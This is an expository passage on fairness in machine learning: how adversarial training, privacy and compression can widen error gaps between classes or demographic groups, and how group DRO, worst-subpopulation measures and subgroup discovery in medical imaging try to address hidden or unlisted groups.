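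Language models can pick up shortcuts from pretraining and from fine-tuning. Gui and Ji (2025), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in LLMs via Causality-Aware Post-Training*, used a method that separates the events in a question from the reasoning about them. With this method and only 100 training examples, models with about 3 billion parameters outperformed larger ones on reasoning tests, including tests on data that differed from the training data. A model fine-tuned on insecure code can also start giving harmful answers on unrelated subjects. *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning* (2026) proposes that this happens because the model learns an incidental property of the examples along with the task. In a model with 32 billion parameters, removing the suspected property eliminated the harmful answers and kept 98% of the improvement on the coding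 task.

*Spurious Correlations and Beyond* (2025) shows how such associations could affect patients. It tested whether language models could extract a patient's history of drug use from clinical notes. Llama-70B, an open model from Meta, wrongly inferred drug use in 66% of cases when the note recorded drinking and in 29% when it did not. For smoking, the rates were 61% and 30%. A smaller Llama model, fine-tuned on clinical notes, had lower rates, at 32% and 12% for drinking and 36% and 7% for smoking. It was more accurate for every group, but the relative disadvantage for patients who drank or smoked was larger. Smokers were about twice as likely as non-smokers to get a false record of drug use from Llama-70B, and about five times as likely from the smaller model.

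## How training for robustness can widen gaps between groups

Shortcuts make a model fragile, and one response is to train it for *robustness*, so that its answers stay correct when its inputs change. But a model is robust only to a stated set of changes. An image classifier might still be correct after small adjustments to every pixel but fail on photographs from a new camera. The stated changes are part of the specified domain, and training for them can move errors from one group to another even on unaltered inputs.

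The standard method is *adversarial training*, in which developers train a model on inputs they have altered to cause as much error as possible. They look for the parameters $\theta$ that solve

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}\ \ell(f_\theta(x+\delta),y)\Big]$$

Here $\delta$ is a change to the input $x$, $\|\delta\|$ is its size, and $\varepsilon$ is the largest size allowed. The inner maximum is the highest loss that any allowed change can cause on one example. The outer minimum means that training minimizes the average of these worst losses. With $\varepsilon=0$, the formula reduces to ordinary training. Nobody can find the exact worst change for a large network, so developers approximate it by *projected gradient descent*. They alter the input in several small steps, each in a direction that raises the loss, and pull it back whenever it leaves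 the allowed range.

The model succeeds on an example only if it classifies every allowed version correctly. Its error under attack is therefore its ordinary error plus a *boundary error*, the share of examples that it classifies correctly but would misclassify after some allowed change. Moving the decision boundary away from a dense cluster of examples reduces the boundary error for that cluster, but may cause the model to misclassify examples on the other side. The objective measures only the average error, so it permits any such tradeoff that lowers the average.

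### Cats, cars and balanced data

Xu, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *To be Robust or to be Fair*, measured this effect on CIFAR-10, which contains equal numbers of small photographs of ten kinds of animal and vehicle. They trained one network normally and another adversarially, allowing each colour value to change by up to 8 steps on a scale of 0 to 255. The table gives error rates for the two classes that were hardest for the normally trained network and the two that were easiest.

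| | Cats | Dogs | Cars | Ships |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered images, ordinary training | 11.3% | 10.0% | 1.8% | 3.5% |
| Unaltered images, adversarial training | 34.8% | 26.9% | 6.1% | 6.4% |
| Under attack, ordinary training | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Under attack, adversarial training | 82.7% | 66.4% | 34.3% | 40.8% |

The model lost the most accuracy on unaltered images of cats, and cats also gained the least protection. The model's error on cats under attack fell by 17.3 percentage points, compared with 65.7 for cars. Xu and colleagues saw similar patterns with another network design, a dataset of house numbers, a different type of attack and a different defence. Undersampling can't be the cause in CIFAR-10, because every class has the same number of images.

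These are classes of objects, not groups of people. The size of the effect also depends on the measure. The gap between cats and cars on unaltered images grew from 9.5 points to 28.7, but the error rate for cars rose by a slightly larger factor (3.4) than the rate for cats (3.1). Adversarial training usually lowers average accuracy, and any method that does so might widen the gap in points. Xu and colleagues raised this possibility and used a simple model to check whether adversarial training also redistributes errors.

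### Why the boundary moves towards the more varied class

Suppose two equally common classes lie along a line. The compact class has a mean of −2 and a standard deviation of 1, and the spread-out class has a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 2. A classifier picks a threshold $t$ and assigns everything above it to the spread-out class. With $\Phi$ again the cumulative normal distribution, the error rates are

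$$\text{spread-out: }\Phi\!\left(\frac{t-2}{2}\right),\qquad \text{compact: }\Phi(-(t+2))$$

The average error is lowest where the two density curves cross, because at that point a small move of the threshold adds as many errors in one class as it removes in the other. An attacker who can shift any example by up to $\varepsilon$ will shift it towards the other class. Training against these shifts is the same as ordinary training with the means moved inwards to $m=2-\varepsilon$ and $-m$, so the best threshold satisfies

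$$\tfrac12\,e^{-(t-m)^2/8}=e^{-(t+m)^2/2}$$

Taking logarithms gives $3t^2+10mt+3m^2=8\ln 2$, and the solution that lies between the classes is

$$t=\frac{-5m+\sqrt{16m^2+24\ln 2}}{3}$$

The table shows the resulting errors on unaltered examples.

| Trained against shifts of | Threshold | Spread-out class | Compact class | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary training) | −0.34 | 12.1% | 4.8% | 8.5% |
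| 0.5 | −0.08 | 14.9% | 2.8% | 8.8% |
| 1.0 | 0.24 | 18.9% | 1.3% | 10.1% |

The threshold moves towards the spread-out class because the compact class's density falls more steeply between the two means. At the ordinary threshold, both densities are about 0.10. If every example moves 0.5 towards the other class, the compact class's density at that threshold rises to 0.20 and the spread-out class's to 0.13. Moving the threshold towards the spread-out class then corrects more errors on compact examples than it adds on spread-out ones.

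With shifts of 0.5, the average error on unaltered examples rises by less than half a percentage point, but the gap between the classes grows from about 7 points to 12. Lower accuracy therefore does not fully explain the wider gap. Xu and colleagues prove that, for linear classifiers and two equally common classes of this kind, robust training raises the spread-out class's error on unaltered examples and lowers the compact one's, as long as the shift is less than half the distance between the means.

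Robust training also widens the gap between the classes' errors under attack. If an attacker shifts examples by 1.0, the ordinary threshold gives errors of 25.1% for the spread-out class and 25.5% for the compact one. The threshold trained against that shift gives 35.2% and 10.8%. This training lowers the average error under attack from 25.3% to 23.0%, as intended, but it raises the spread-out class's error with or without an attack.

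CIFAR-10 differs in that ordinary error rose in all four classes in the table, including the easy ones, and every class gained some protection. A moving boundary can explain why cats fared worse than cars, but not why ordinary error rose for cars too.

### When one class is rare

*Understanding the Impact of Adversarial Robustness on Accuracy Disparity* (Hu, Wu and colleagues, 2023) explains both the general loss of accuracy and the additional effect of unequal class sizes. The paper also studies linear classifiers, but gives both classes the same spread and makes one $R$ times as common as the other.

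In their example, each input has 4 strong features, which average 1 in one class and −1 in the other, and 48 weak ones, which average 0.5 and −0.5. Every feature has a standard deviation of 1, and an attacker can change each feature by up to 0.75. That is enough to flip the sign of a weak feature's average, so the best robust classifier ignores all 48. An ordinary classifier benefits from them because together they carry more information than the strong ones. With equal class sizes, ignoring them raises the error from about 0.003% to 2.3% in both classes.

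When one class is about 7.4 times as common as the other, the ordinary classifier still misclassifies fewer than 0.1% of each class. But the robust classifier misclassifies 50% of the rare class and fewer than 0.1% of the common one. Its average error is only about 6%, because the rare class makes up 12% of the examples.

The attack also reduces the dependable part of each strong feature from 1 to 0.25. When the evidence in an input is weak, favoring the more common class leads to fewer errors overall, so the robust classifier guesses that class more often. Hu and colleagues prove that when class sizes are unequal, the best robust classifier always has a larger accuracy gap between classes than the best ordinary one. The extra gap grows with the imbalance until the rare class's error reaches 50%.

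The proof assumes that the data follow normal distributions. Robustness also lowers accuracy on heavy-tailed data, in which extreme values are more common, but Hu and colleagues found that class imbalance affects the gap there in a fundamentally different way. Developers therefore can't predict the size of the gap from class sizes alone.

### Stronger protection and wider gaps

Ma, Wang and Liu (2022), in *On the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Fairness*, varied the size of the changes allowed to inputs during training. Larger changes led to larger differences between classes in accuracy under attack.

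More recent models show the same pattern. *GF-Score* (Shah, Visavadiya and Padala, 2026) examined 17 CIFAR-10 models built to be robust. It scored each class by a guaranteed lower limit on the average change an attacker must make to an image to alter the model's answer. However, cats had the lowest score in 13 models and dogs in the other four, which suggests that the cause lies mainly in the images. The table compares the five models with the highest overall scores and the five with the lowest.

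| | Five highest | Five lowest |
|---|---|---|
| Gap between best and worst class | 0.32 to 0.44 | 0.11 to 0.23 |
| Score of the worst class | 0.22 to 0.34 | 0.02 to 0.05 |
| Gini coefficient | 0.11 to 0.14 | 0.19 to 0.33 |

Shah and colleagues emphasise the wider gap in the more robust models. But those models also protected the worst class much better and had a lower Gini coefficient, which measures inequality relative to the average. The comparison does not include normally trained models, so it can't show how much ordinary accuracy each class loses through adversarial training.

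### From classes of objects to groups of people

A class is a set of examples with the same right answer, whereas a demographic group usually contains people with different right answers. Training that affects classes differently also affects groups differently when the classes are more common in some groups than in others. In the two-class example, suppose two groups of equal size are alike within each class, but the spread-out class makes up 30% of the first group and 70% of the second. Ordinary training gives them error rates of 7.0% and 9.9%. Training against shifts of 1.0 lowers the first group's rate slightly, to 6.6%, but raises the second's to 13.6%. Groups can also differ within a class, for instance if one group's positive cases lie closer to the boundary.

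Nanda, Dooley and colleagues (2021), in *Fairness Through Robustness*, found such differences in photographs of faces. For each group $P$, they measured the share of members whom a model classifies correctly and who lie more than a distance $\tau$ from the decision boundary:

$$\hat I_P(\tau)=\frac{|\{(x,y)\in P:\ d_\theta(x)>\tau,\ \hat y=y\}|}{|P|}$$

Here $d_\theta(x)$ is the distance from $x$ to the nearest boundary, and $\hat y$ is the model's prediction. In every network design tested for predicting people's age group, photographs of Black people tended to lie closer to a boundary than other photographs, and photographs of Asian people tended to lie farther away. Nanda and colleagues acknowledge that predicting age from a face is a flawed task and use it only to demonstrate the measurement.

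Two attack methods agreed on whether a group was more or less robust than the rest in 94% of 755 comparisons. A third method, which estimates a guaranteed minimum distance, was less reliable. On a simple model whose distances the researchers could calculate exactly, it got the direction right in 67% of cases, compared with 83% for each attack.

Nanda and colleagues showed that a classifier can be equally accurate for two groups but less robust for one of them. In one of their constructed examples, two classifiers label every point correctly. An attacker could flip the first classifier's predictions for 70% of one group and 30% of the other, and the second classifier's predictions for 30% of each group. The researchers trained their networks normally, so they did not test whether adversarial training widens gaps between demographic groups.

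Rivas and Frank (2026) test this more directly in *Robustness Within a Fairness Budget*. They used a logistic regression (a simple linear model) and a small neural network to predict from US census data who earns over $50,000. They attacked the models by changing numerical entries such as age and weekly working hours, and averaged the results over three random seeds. The selection gap below is the difference between men and women in the share predicted to be high earners. The detection gap is the difference in the share of actual high earners whom the model identifies. Both gaps are in percentage points, in men's favour.

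| Model and training | Selection gap, unaltered | Selection gap, attacked | Detection gap, unaltered | Detection gap, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic, ordinary | 19.0 | 23.9 | 12.2 | 14.0 |
| Logistic, adversarial | 18.5 | 19.2 | 17.3 | 16.1 |
| Network, ordinary | 18.6 | 24.2 | 8.0 | 6.4 |
| Network, adversarial | 18.3 | 18.9 | 8.7 | 9.9 |

Adversarial training prevented most of the growth in the selection gap under attack but barely changed the gap on unaltered data. The detection gap on unaltered data rose by 5 points in the logistic model and by less than 1 in the network. That gap's standard deviation across seeds was over 4 points in every case, so three seeds are too few to establish an increase. Rivas and Frank cite a 2021 experiment on the same data in which adversarial training made error rates more unequal by one measure. Still, the evidence that adversarial training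 harms demographic groups is much weaker than the evidence that it harms some object classes.

### Correcting the gap during training

Developers can add the missing requirement to the objective. Xu and colleagues proposed *fair robust learning*, which limits how far any class's ordinary error and boundary error may exceed the average. During training, the method checks these limits on separate validation data. If a class exceeds a limit, the method either gives that class's errors more weight (reweighting) or trains the model against larger changes to that class's examples (remargining).

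| Training on CIFAR-10 | Average error, unaltered | Worst class, unaltered | Average error, attacked | Worst class, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial | 15.5% | 33.8% | 56.4% | 82.7% |
| With reweighting | 16.0% | 22.5% | 57.6% | 73.3% |
| With reweighting and remargining | 17.0% | 26.8% | 52.7% | 69.5% |

Reweighting cut the worst class's ordinary error by 11 points and raised the average error by only half a point, so much of the original gap was avoidable. But extra weight alone does little for a class's robustness. When Xu and colleagues put more weight on the boundary error for deer, that error fell but the ordinary error for deer rose. Training the model on deer images with larger changes lowered the boundary error without raising the ordinary error.

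Even with both corrections, the model misclassified about 70% of examples from the worst class under attack. *Towards Class-wise Fair Adversarial Training via Anti-Bias Soft Label Distillation* (2025) reviews later methods, many of which also adjust the weight or attack strength for each class. One method trains for whichever class is doing worst, much as worst-group training does for groups. All these methods require developers to know which classes or groups to compare.

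### When robustness and fairness support each other

Chai and Wang (2023), in *To Be Robust and to Be Fair*, argue that robustness and fairness can be aligned. They consider an attacker who wants to widen the gap between groups rather than cause errors in general. On celebrity photographs, a small change to the images widened the gap in true positive rate between younger and older people from 3 percentage points to 86. A model that passes a fairness test on unaltered data can therefore become unfair when its inputs are changed slightly.

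An attack on fairness widens the gap between groups by lowering the scores of the disadvantaged group and raising those of the advantaged group. An attack on accuracy also lowers the score of a member of the disadvantaged group whose right answer is "yes", and raises the score of a member of the advantaged group whose right answer is "no". Training against attacks on accuracy therefore protects these people from attacks on fairness too. For everyone else, the two attacks push scores in opposite directions, but Chai and Wang derive limits on how much protection can differ between similar cases, assuming that the model's scores change smoothly.

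*On the Alignment between Fairness and Accuracy* (Chai, Jang and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments on four datasets in which adversarial training slowed the growth of gaps between groups under attack. Adding a fairness method slowed it further, but fairness methods alone gave little protection.

This is compatible with the results on cats and cars, because Xu and colleagues found wider gaps on unaltered images, whereas Chai and Wang measured how fast gaps grow under attack. The census results of Rivas and Frank fit both findings. Adversarial training removed 86% to 90% of the growth in the selection gap under attack but barely changed the original gap. The attack on fairness is also an extreme case because it pushes the two groups in opposite directions, which ordinary noise or a new camera would rarely do.

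Mild adversarial training can sometimes also improve results on unaltered data. In *Utilizing Adversarial Examples for Bias Mitigation and Accuracy Enhancement* (2024), training with very small changes made a model more accurate at recognising smiles, big noses and wavy hair in celebrity photographs. It also improved measures of fairness between men and women for smiles and wavy hair, but not for big noses.

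### When fairness reduces robustness

Making a classifier fairer can also make it less robust. *Fairness Increases Adversarial Vulnerability* (Tran, Zhu and colleagues, 2022) analyses two classes with different spreads, like those in the example above, and adds a classifier that equalises their error rates. With the same numbers as before, its threshold is −0.67 and both classes have an error of 9.1%. Equalising the error rates moves the threshold towards the compact class, whereas robust training moves it towards the spread-out one.

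| Threshold chosen for | Average error, unaltered | Average error, shifts of 1.0 | Spread-out class, shifts of 1.0 | Compact class, shifts of 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal errors | 9.1% | 28.6% | 20.2% | 36.9% |
| Lowest ordinary error | 8.5% | 25.3% | 25.1% | 25.5% |
| Lowest error under attack | 10.1% | 23.0% | 35.2% | 10.8% |

The fair threshold runs through a denser part of the compact class, so more examples are close enough for an attacker to push across it. Fairness therefore reduces average robustness, but it makes the spread-out class more robust than either alternative does.

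Tran and colleagues found the same conflict in neural networks. When they trained networks to predict ethnicity from faces, a task they too call ethically flawed, penalising unequal losses between groups raised boundary errors by up to 9%. This happens partly because standard loss functions have no upper limit, so a few badly misclassified examples can move the boundary a long way. Capping the loss on each example reduced the conflict.

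Rivas and Frank show that developers can pursue both robustness and smaller gaps between groups, with some loss of accuracy. They combined adversarial training with a limit on the difference between men's and women's average scores. In the logistic model, this cut the selection gap on unaltered data from 18.5 points to 9.1. Under attack, balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies on high and low earners) fell from 71.9% to 67.3%, still above the 64.1% from ordinary training.

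Most of the change came from selecting fewer men, whose selection rate fell by 8.4 points while women's rose by about 1. The share of actual high earners that the model identified fell by 15.8 points for men and rose by 4.5 for women, reversing the detection gap to 3 points in women's favour. Rivas and Frank prove that equal selection rates are compatible with a detection gap of any size in either direction, so developers who limit one gap still have to check the others.

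### Augmentation, compression and private training

Other changes to training can also harm some groups more than others. *Data augmentation* adds altered copies of the training examples, such as cropped, flipped or recoloured images, to teach a model to ignore certain differences, but those differences matter for some people. For example, flipping chest X-rays from left to right teaches a model to ignore which side the heart is on, even though this is a useful sign for the few patients whose heart is on the right.

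*Compression* makes a model smaller by removing parameters or storing them less precisely. If developers check only whether average accuracy drops, they may remove parameters that matter mainly for rare cases. Tran and colleagues cite earlier studies in which removing parameters led to unequal outcomes.

The mechanism is clearer for *differentially private training*, which limits how much a model can reveal about any person in its training data. For each example, the standard method computes a gradient, the adjustment to the model's parameters that would reduce the loss on that example. It shortens any gradient longer than a set limit, averages the results and adds random noise. Cresswell explains in *Trustworthy AI Must Account for Interactions* (2025) that examples from an underrepresented or difficult group tend to have higher losses and therefore longer gradients, so the method shortens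 theirs the most.

Suppose a group supplies 5% of the examples and its gradients are ten times as long as everyone else's. Without private training's limit on gradient length, the group accounts for about 34% of the total gradient length. If the limit equals the length of the other gradients, the group's share falls to 5%. Ordinary training would correct the model's errors on this group faster because they are large, and private training removes that advantage.

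## Groups that nobody named

Reweighting, subsampling and fair robust learning all need a list of the groups or classes to protect. So does *group distributionally robust optimisation* (group DRO), the widely used method in Idrissi and colleagues' comparison that minimises the worst group's loss. None of these methods guarantees anything for a group that the developers did not think of or had no records to identify.

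### Training for the worst group on a list

Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, adapted group DRO to large neural networks, a year before the study of memorisation described earlier. The developers first divide the training data into a set of groups $\mathcal G$, where group $g$ has its own distribution $P_g$. Instead of the average loss, training then minimises the highest loss of any group:

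$$\min_\theta\ \max_{g\in\mathcal G}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P_g}\big[\ell(f_\theta(x),y)\big]$$

Recomputing every group's loss after each small change to the model would take too long. The algorithm instead keeps a weight $q_g$ for each group and updates the weights along with the model. Each training step has four parts:

1. Pick a group at random, with equal chances, and draw one training example from it.
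2. Compute the loss $\ell$ on that example and multiply the group's weight by $e^{\eta\ell}$, where $\eta$ is a small step size.
3. Divide all the weights by their sum, so that they add up to 1 again.
4. Adjust the model to reduce the loss on the example, by an amount proportional to the group's weight.

Suppose two groups each have a weight of 0.5, the step size is 0.1, and an example from the first group has a loss of 2. That group's weight rises to $0.5\times e^{0.2}\approx 0.61$, or 0.55 after rescaling. A group with persistently high loss keeps gaining weight until the model improves on it.

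Weights based on group size don't respond in this way. On MultiNLI, the sentence-pair dataset, sampling all groups equally gave a worst-group accuracy of 64.8%, compared with 66.4% from ordinary training and 77.7% from group DRO. The model trained with equal sampling fitted the rarest group very closely at the expense of the others.

If no listed group has an average loss above $L$, then no population that mixes those groups can have one either, whatever the proportions. But this guarantee assumes that the make-up within each group stays the same. If the list contains only "women" and "men", the guarantee does not cover a clinic that treats mostly women over 80.

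The guarantee also fails on new cases if the model has memorised its training examples. With standard settings on CelebA, group DRO got 41.1% of the worst group right on new photographs, the same as ordinary training. With strong regularisation, group DRO reached 86.7% and ordinary training 37.8%. Because training loss predicts loss on new cases less reliably for small groups, Sagawa and colleagues also tried adding $C/\sqrt{n_g}$ to each group's loss, where $n_g$ is the group's size and $C$ a constant. On Waterbirds, this raised worst-group accuracy from 84.6% to 90.5% but lowered average accuracy from 96.6% to 93.7%.

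If developers list every group they can think of, training may need many more steps. For a class of simple models, Sagawa and colleagues prove an upper bound on the gap between the algorithm's worst-group loss and the best achievable one. The bound grows slightly faster than the number of groups and shrinks with the square root of the number of training steps, so doubling the number of groups takes more than four times as many steps for the same guarantee.

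An imperfect list of groups can still help. In one experiment, Sagawa and colleagues replaced gender in CelebA with whether the person was wearing lipstick, and added four irrelevant attributes such as eyeglasses. This gave group DRO 64 groups, none defined by gender. Its worst-group accuracy on the original four groups was 78.9%, not far below the 86.7% it achieved with the correct list. Lipstick worked because it correlates closely with gender in these photographs.

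*Subgroups Matter for Robust Bias Mitigation* (2025) tested group DRO and resampling with different groupings. Training on groups defined by the shortcut and the label sometimes reduced a gap between two groups more than training on those two groups did. A hospital might therefore reduce a gap between men and women more by grouping its X-rays by scanner and diagnosis than by sex, if the scanner is the shortcut behind the gap.

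### Where two attributes meet

Checking attributes one at a time can miss a group defined by a combination of them, even if the list includes the right attributes. The table uses made-up figures to show the errors of a model tested on 2,000 patients.

| | Men | Women | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 65 | 140 of 1,100 (12.7%) | 10 of 400 (2.5%) | 150 of 1,500 (10%) |
| 65 or over | 10 of 400 (2.5%) | 40 of 100 (40%) | 50 of 500 (10%) |
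| All ages | 150 of 1,500 (10%) | 50 of 500 (10%) | 200 of 2,000 (10%) |

A model can have a 10% error rate for men, for women, for younger patients and for older patients, yet a 40% error rate for older women. Audits by sex and by age would find no gap, and group DRO with those four groups would not favour any of them. The model's low error rates for younger women and older men offset its high error rate for older women in both audits. Real errors would rarely cancel so exactly, but partial cancellation can still make a large gap look small.

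Li, Namkoong and Xia (2024), in *Evaluating Model Performance Under Worst-case Subpopulations*, found that the error of a model for predicting the right dose of warfarin, a blood thinner, varied significantly across combinations of age and race. Examining age or race alone did not show this variation. A model that classified land use in satellite images had about the same accuracy across regions and across years, but its accuracy varied across combinations of region and year.

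Checking every combination of attributes soon becomes impossible. Ten yes-or-no attributes give 1,024 combinations, so a test of 2,000 people would average about two people per combination.

### One label, several kinds of case

Sometimes the records omit the important difference. *Hidden stratification* occurs when a single label covers several kinds of case that differ in how hard they are to recognise or in how much a mistake matters. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) studied a public set of 112,120 chest X-rays labelled for 14 conditions. One of these is pneumothorax, a collapsed lung, which doctors commonly treat by inserting a chest drain. The label doesn't distinguish patients who already have a drain from those who don't.

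A radiologist reviewing the errors of a network trained on this dataset noticed that many of the cases it missed had no drain. The researchers then labelled the drains in the test set and scored cases with and without drains separately. The last column shows the share of the network's positive predictions that were correct.

| Collapsed lungs in the test set | Share of cases | AUROC | Correct positive predictions |
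|---|---|---|---|
| With a chest drain | 80% | 0.94 | 90% |
| Without a chest drain | 20% | 0.77 | 60% |
| All | 100% | 0.87 | |

The software uses the chest drain as a shortcut, so it performs best on patients who have already been treated and need it least. Treated cases are usually benign, whereas an untreated collapsed lung can be life-threatening. A hospital that bought the software for its overall AUROC of 0.87 would be relying on a figure that mostly reflects performance on patients whose doctors had already found the problem.

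A model can fail on a hidden group without relying on a shortcut. A network that detected hip fractures with an AUROC of 0.994 missed 1.9% of fractures overall but 10% of the subtle ones. Only 38 of the 643 fractures were subtle, so they had little effect on the overall figure. Rarity isn't always the cause. In a set of bone and joint X-rays labelled normal or abnormal, a network did worst on degenerative joint disease (AUROC 0.76), which made up 43% of the abnormal cases, and best on metal hardware (AUROC 0.98), which appeared in only 11%. The signs of degenerative disease are subtle, and only 60% of those cases had originally been labelled abnormal.

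Oakden-Rayner and colleagues describe three ways to look for such groups. Experts can list in advance every kind of case that matters and label the test set by kind, but this is slow and misses any they leave out. A reviewer can look for patterns among the errors, as the radiologist did, but may overlook rare cases. An algorithm can sort the cases into clusters of similar images and compare their error rates.

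When the researchers clustered the collapsed-lung images, 84% of those in a low-error cluster showed a drain, compared with 17% in a high-error one. But clustering barely separated the kinds of case in the bone and joint X-rays. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) gives one reason clustering can fail. During training, a network learns to ignore differences that don't help with its task, such as how staff took the image, so its internal representation may no longer contain the differences needed to find the groups.

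### Searching for groups instead of listing them

Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues tested automatic searching on a larger scale in *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* (2026). They used 223,228 chest X-rays with unusually detailed records and trained a network to detect cardiomegaly, an enlarged heart. A clustering algorithm then divided the images into 15 groups, using both the network's predictions and CLIP's descriptions of the images. Because CLIP was trained differently, its descriptions might preserve details that the network had learned to ignore.

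The researchers fitted the groups on 22,263 validation images, then assigned 22,281 separate test images to them. They compared each group with all the other test images and applied a Bonferroni correction, which requires stronger evidence for each comparison as the number of comparisons grows. Sensitivity is the share of enlarged hearts that the network detected.

| | Range across groups from records | Range across discovered groups | Discovered gaps that survived validation |
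|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.80 to 0.94 | 0.61 to 0.92 | 11 of 15 |
| Sensitivity | 0.39 to 0.60 | 0.10 to 0.98 | 7 of 15 |
| AUROC | 0.82 to 0.88 | 0.67 to 0.89 | 1 of 15 |

Ten of the 15 gaps in specificity, the share of normal hearts that the network correctly classified as normal, also remained. The search found much larger differences than an audit by sex, age, race and other recorded attributes did. In one group, mostly men with a high body mass index, the network missed about 90% of enlarged hearts.

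Some of these differences come from the search method. The algorithm used the network's predictions but not the true diagnoses, so it could not deliberately collect the network's mistakes. The group with a sensitivity of 0.98 had a specificity of 0.02 because the network predicted an enlarged heart for almost everyone in it. About 61% of the group did have one, so the accuracy was 0.61. Even if the network's probabilities were perfectly reliable, a search that gathered patients with around a 60% chance of disease would produce a group like this.

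Only one gap in AUROC remained, which suggests that the network ranks patients about equally well within most groups, but that the groups' scores lie at different distances from the threshold for reporting disease. The comparison of 117 chest X-ray models found a similar pattern for race. A missed diagnosis is no less serious for the patient under this explanation, but changing the threshold might help more than retraining.

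The discovered groups matched image characteristics more closely than demographics. They were most strongly associated with whether the X-ray showed the chest from the front or the side, and with the direction the rays passed through the patient. Sex was mildly associated with five groups. Other groups had no clear explanation in the records. When Bissoto and colleagues replaced CLIP with a version trained on biomedical images, the range of accuracy was similar but the groups were different. Four of the 15 were now associated with lung disease, compared with none before. A single search therefore does not find every group that a network performs poorly on.

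Developers can use discovered groups for training as well as for monitoring after release. One of the worst-performing groups contained many patients with pacemakers. When Bissoto and colleagues applied group DRO using only membership of that group, balanced accuracy on pacemaker cases rose from 70.0% to 73.2%. They had pacemaker labels for only 200 test images, so chance could explain the gain.

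### Guarding against every large group

An alternative is to give up on naming groups and set only a minimum size. Li and colleagues choose a set of attributes $Z$, such as age, race and medical history, and a minimum share $\alpha$ of the population. They then ask for the highest average loss in any group that the attributes can define and that makes up at least that share:

$$W_\alpha=\max_{Q}\ \mathbb{E}_{Z\sim Q}\big[\mu(Z)\big],\qquad \mu(Z)=\mathbb{E}\big[\ell(f(X),Y)\mid Z\big]$$

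Here $Q$ ranges over all such groups, and $\mu(Z)$ is the expected loss for people with attributes $Z$. We can compute $W_\alpha$ by estimating $\mu(Z)$ for each person, sorting people from highest to lowest, and averaging $\mu(Z)$ over the top fraction $\alpha$, so there is no need to search through the groups one by one. In the invented table, older women make up 5% of patients, so with $Z$ set to age and sex, $W_{0.05}$ is their error rate of 40%. For $\alpha=0.1$, the worst group is the older women plus an equal number of younger men, and its error rate is about 26%. If $Z$ contains only sex, $\mu(Z)$ is 10% for everyone, so the measure doesn't reveal any group with a higher error rate.

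For warfarin, Li and colleagues chose 5% because the smallest racial group made up that share of patients aged 50 or over. They tested four kinds of model on 4,788 patients and let $Z$ include every available feature. On the worst 5%, the loss was up to six times the average, and a simple linear model did about as well as the more complex ones.

The measure can also distinguish between models that score about the same on a standard test. Four satellite-image models had accuracies between 59% and 61% on images from the years they were trained on. One of them, based on CLIP, had a much lower worst-case loss than the others, although a different model had the lowest average loss. On images from later years, the CLIP-based model had the highest accuracy, at 56% compared with 51% to 53% for the others. On images from Africa, the hardest region, its accuracy was 38%, compared with 31% to 33%. Four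 models are too few to show that the measure usually predicts accuracy on later images.

Developers who know nothing about $Z$ can still calculate a limit. A group's errors cannot exceed the total number of errors, so if the average error is $R$ and the group's share is $\gamma_g$, then

$$R_g\le\min\Big(1,\ \frac{R}{\gamma_g}\Big)$$

An average error rate of 3.4% allows an error rate of up to 68% in a group that makes up 5% of the population. Among 1,000 people, this would happen if all 34 errors fell on the same 50 people. A group that makes up less than 3.4% of the population could have an error rate of 100%.

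*Boosted CVaR Classification* (Zhai, Dan and colleagues, 2021) shows that some group always reaches this limit if any set of people of the right size counts as a group. One such group is the 34 people with wrong predictions plus any 16 others. Those 50 people may have nothing in common, so the injustice that the limit describes is possible but not likely.

Minimising the worst case over all such sets also adds nothing to ordinary training. If a model always gives the same answer to the same input, its worst-case error depends only on its average error and $\alpha$, so the model with the lowest average error also has the lowest worst-case error. This measure can be badly misleading. In the earlier example, an adjustment during training cut the average error from 3.4% to 2.95%, which lowered the upper limit on the error of a group of 5% from 68% to 59%, but it raised the actual small group's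 error from 30% to 40%.

This kind of protection is also sensitive to wrong labels. If 2% of the test labels are wrong, a perfect model will appear to make errors on 2% of people, and they will make up 40% of the 5% of people with the highest losses. Training that concentrates on the highest losses would push the model to reproduce the wrong labels. Sagawa and colleagues chose listed groups partly for a related reason, since protecting against every possible shift can produce a model suited to populations that will never exist.

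Zhai and colleagues suggest choosing at random among several models for each prediction. Suppose five models are each 90% accurate and, for every person, at least four of the five are right. With a single model, the error on the worst tenth of people is 100%. With a random choice among the five, nobody's chance of an error exceeds 20%. The average error is still 10%, but it is spread more evenly. If the models are used for diagnosis, a patient's result can depend on the random draw.

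Choosing $Z$ is a compromise between these extremes. The measure can miss the group that matters if $Z$ includes few attributes, but it approaches the limit that average error already gives as $Z$ comes to include every detail of every case.

### Guessing who belongs to which group

Much recent work tries to infer the groups from the data and then apply methods that need a list of groups. *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence* (2026) flagged likely minority images in Waterbirds by how sensitive a trained network was to altered versions of them. Retraining with the inferred groups raised worst-group accuracy from 57.3% to 80.8%, while the majority groups lost one to two points. The method flagged about twice as many images as there were minority cases. Giving extra weight to some majority images did little harm, whereas missing the minority images would have left them underweighted. The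 result comes from one dataset and one random seed.

*Fair Dataset Distillation via Cross-Group Barycenter Alignment* (2026) filled in missing group labels by clustering images on their pixels. Using these labels gave fairer results than ignoring the groups, but they were less reliable for photographs of objects and faces than for simpler pictures of clothing.

Model selection is another obstacle. Forming the groups and choosing the final model both normally require group labels, so *ProME* (2026) treats them as two parts of one problem. Idrissi and colleagues found that choosing a model by its average accuracy, instead of using group labels, can substantially reduce accuracy on the worst group.

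Inferring a protected attribute such as sex or race also has legal and ethical limits. *Calibration Beats Robust Training for Worst-Group Coverage* (2026) points out that inference assigns a sensitive label to people who never disclosed one, sometimes wrongly. It recommends the practice only where the operator already holds the attribute lawfully, or in an internal audit that never affects decisions about individuals. Data-protection rules may forbid even accurate inference.

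### False alarms and missed gaps

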